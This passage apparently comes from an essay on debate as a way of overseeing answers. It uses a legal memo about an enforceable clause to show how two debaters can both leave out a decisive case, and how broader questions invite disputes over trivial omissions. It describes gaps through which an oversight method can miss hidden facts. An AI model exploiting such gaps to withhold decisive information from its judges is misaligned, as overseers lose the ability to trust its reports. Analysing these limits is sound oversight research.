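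Both debaters may also know about the ninth case and not mention it. Suppose one argues that the court will enforce the clause for two years and the other says six months, but the ninth case shows that the court won't enforce it at all. If the judge has to choose between the two answers, mentioning the case may help neither debater.

Other missing facts don't bear on the question the judge was asked. For example, the company might have only until Friday to sue, but the deadline doesn't affect whether the clause is enforceable. A debater with a limited number of statements therefore has no reason to use one to mention it. An opponent also gains nothing by correcting the impression that the company's lawyer was careless.

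The company could ask a broader question, such as whether the memo leaves out anything that would change its decision. An opponent could then win by naming the ninth case or the deadline. It could also try to win by naming trivial omissions, so the judge would have to decide which omissions matter. Experts may disagree about that, as the scientists who rated the *Nature* reviews often did. If neither debater knows about the ninth case, a broader question won't help, and somebody will have to search for it independently.
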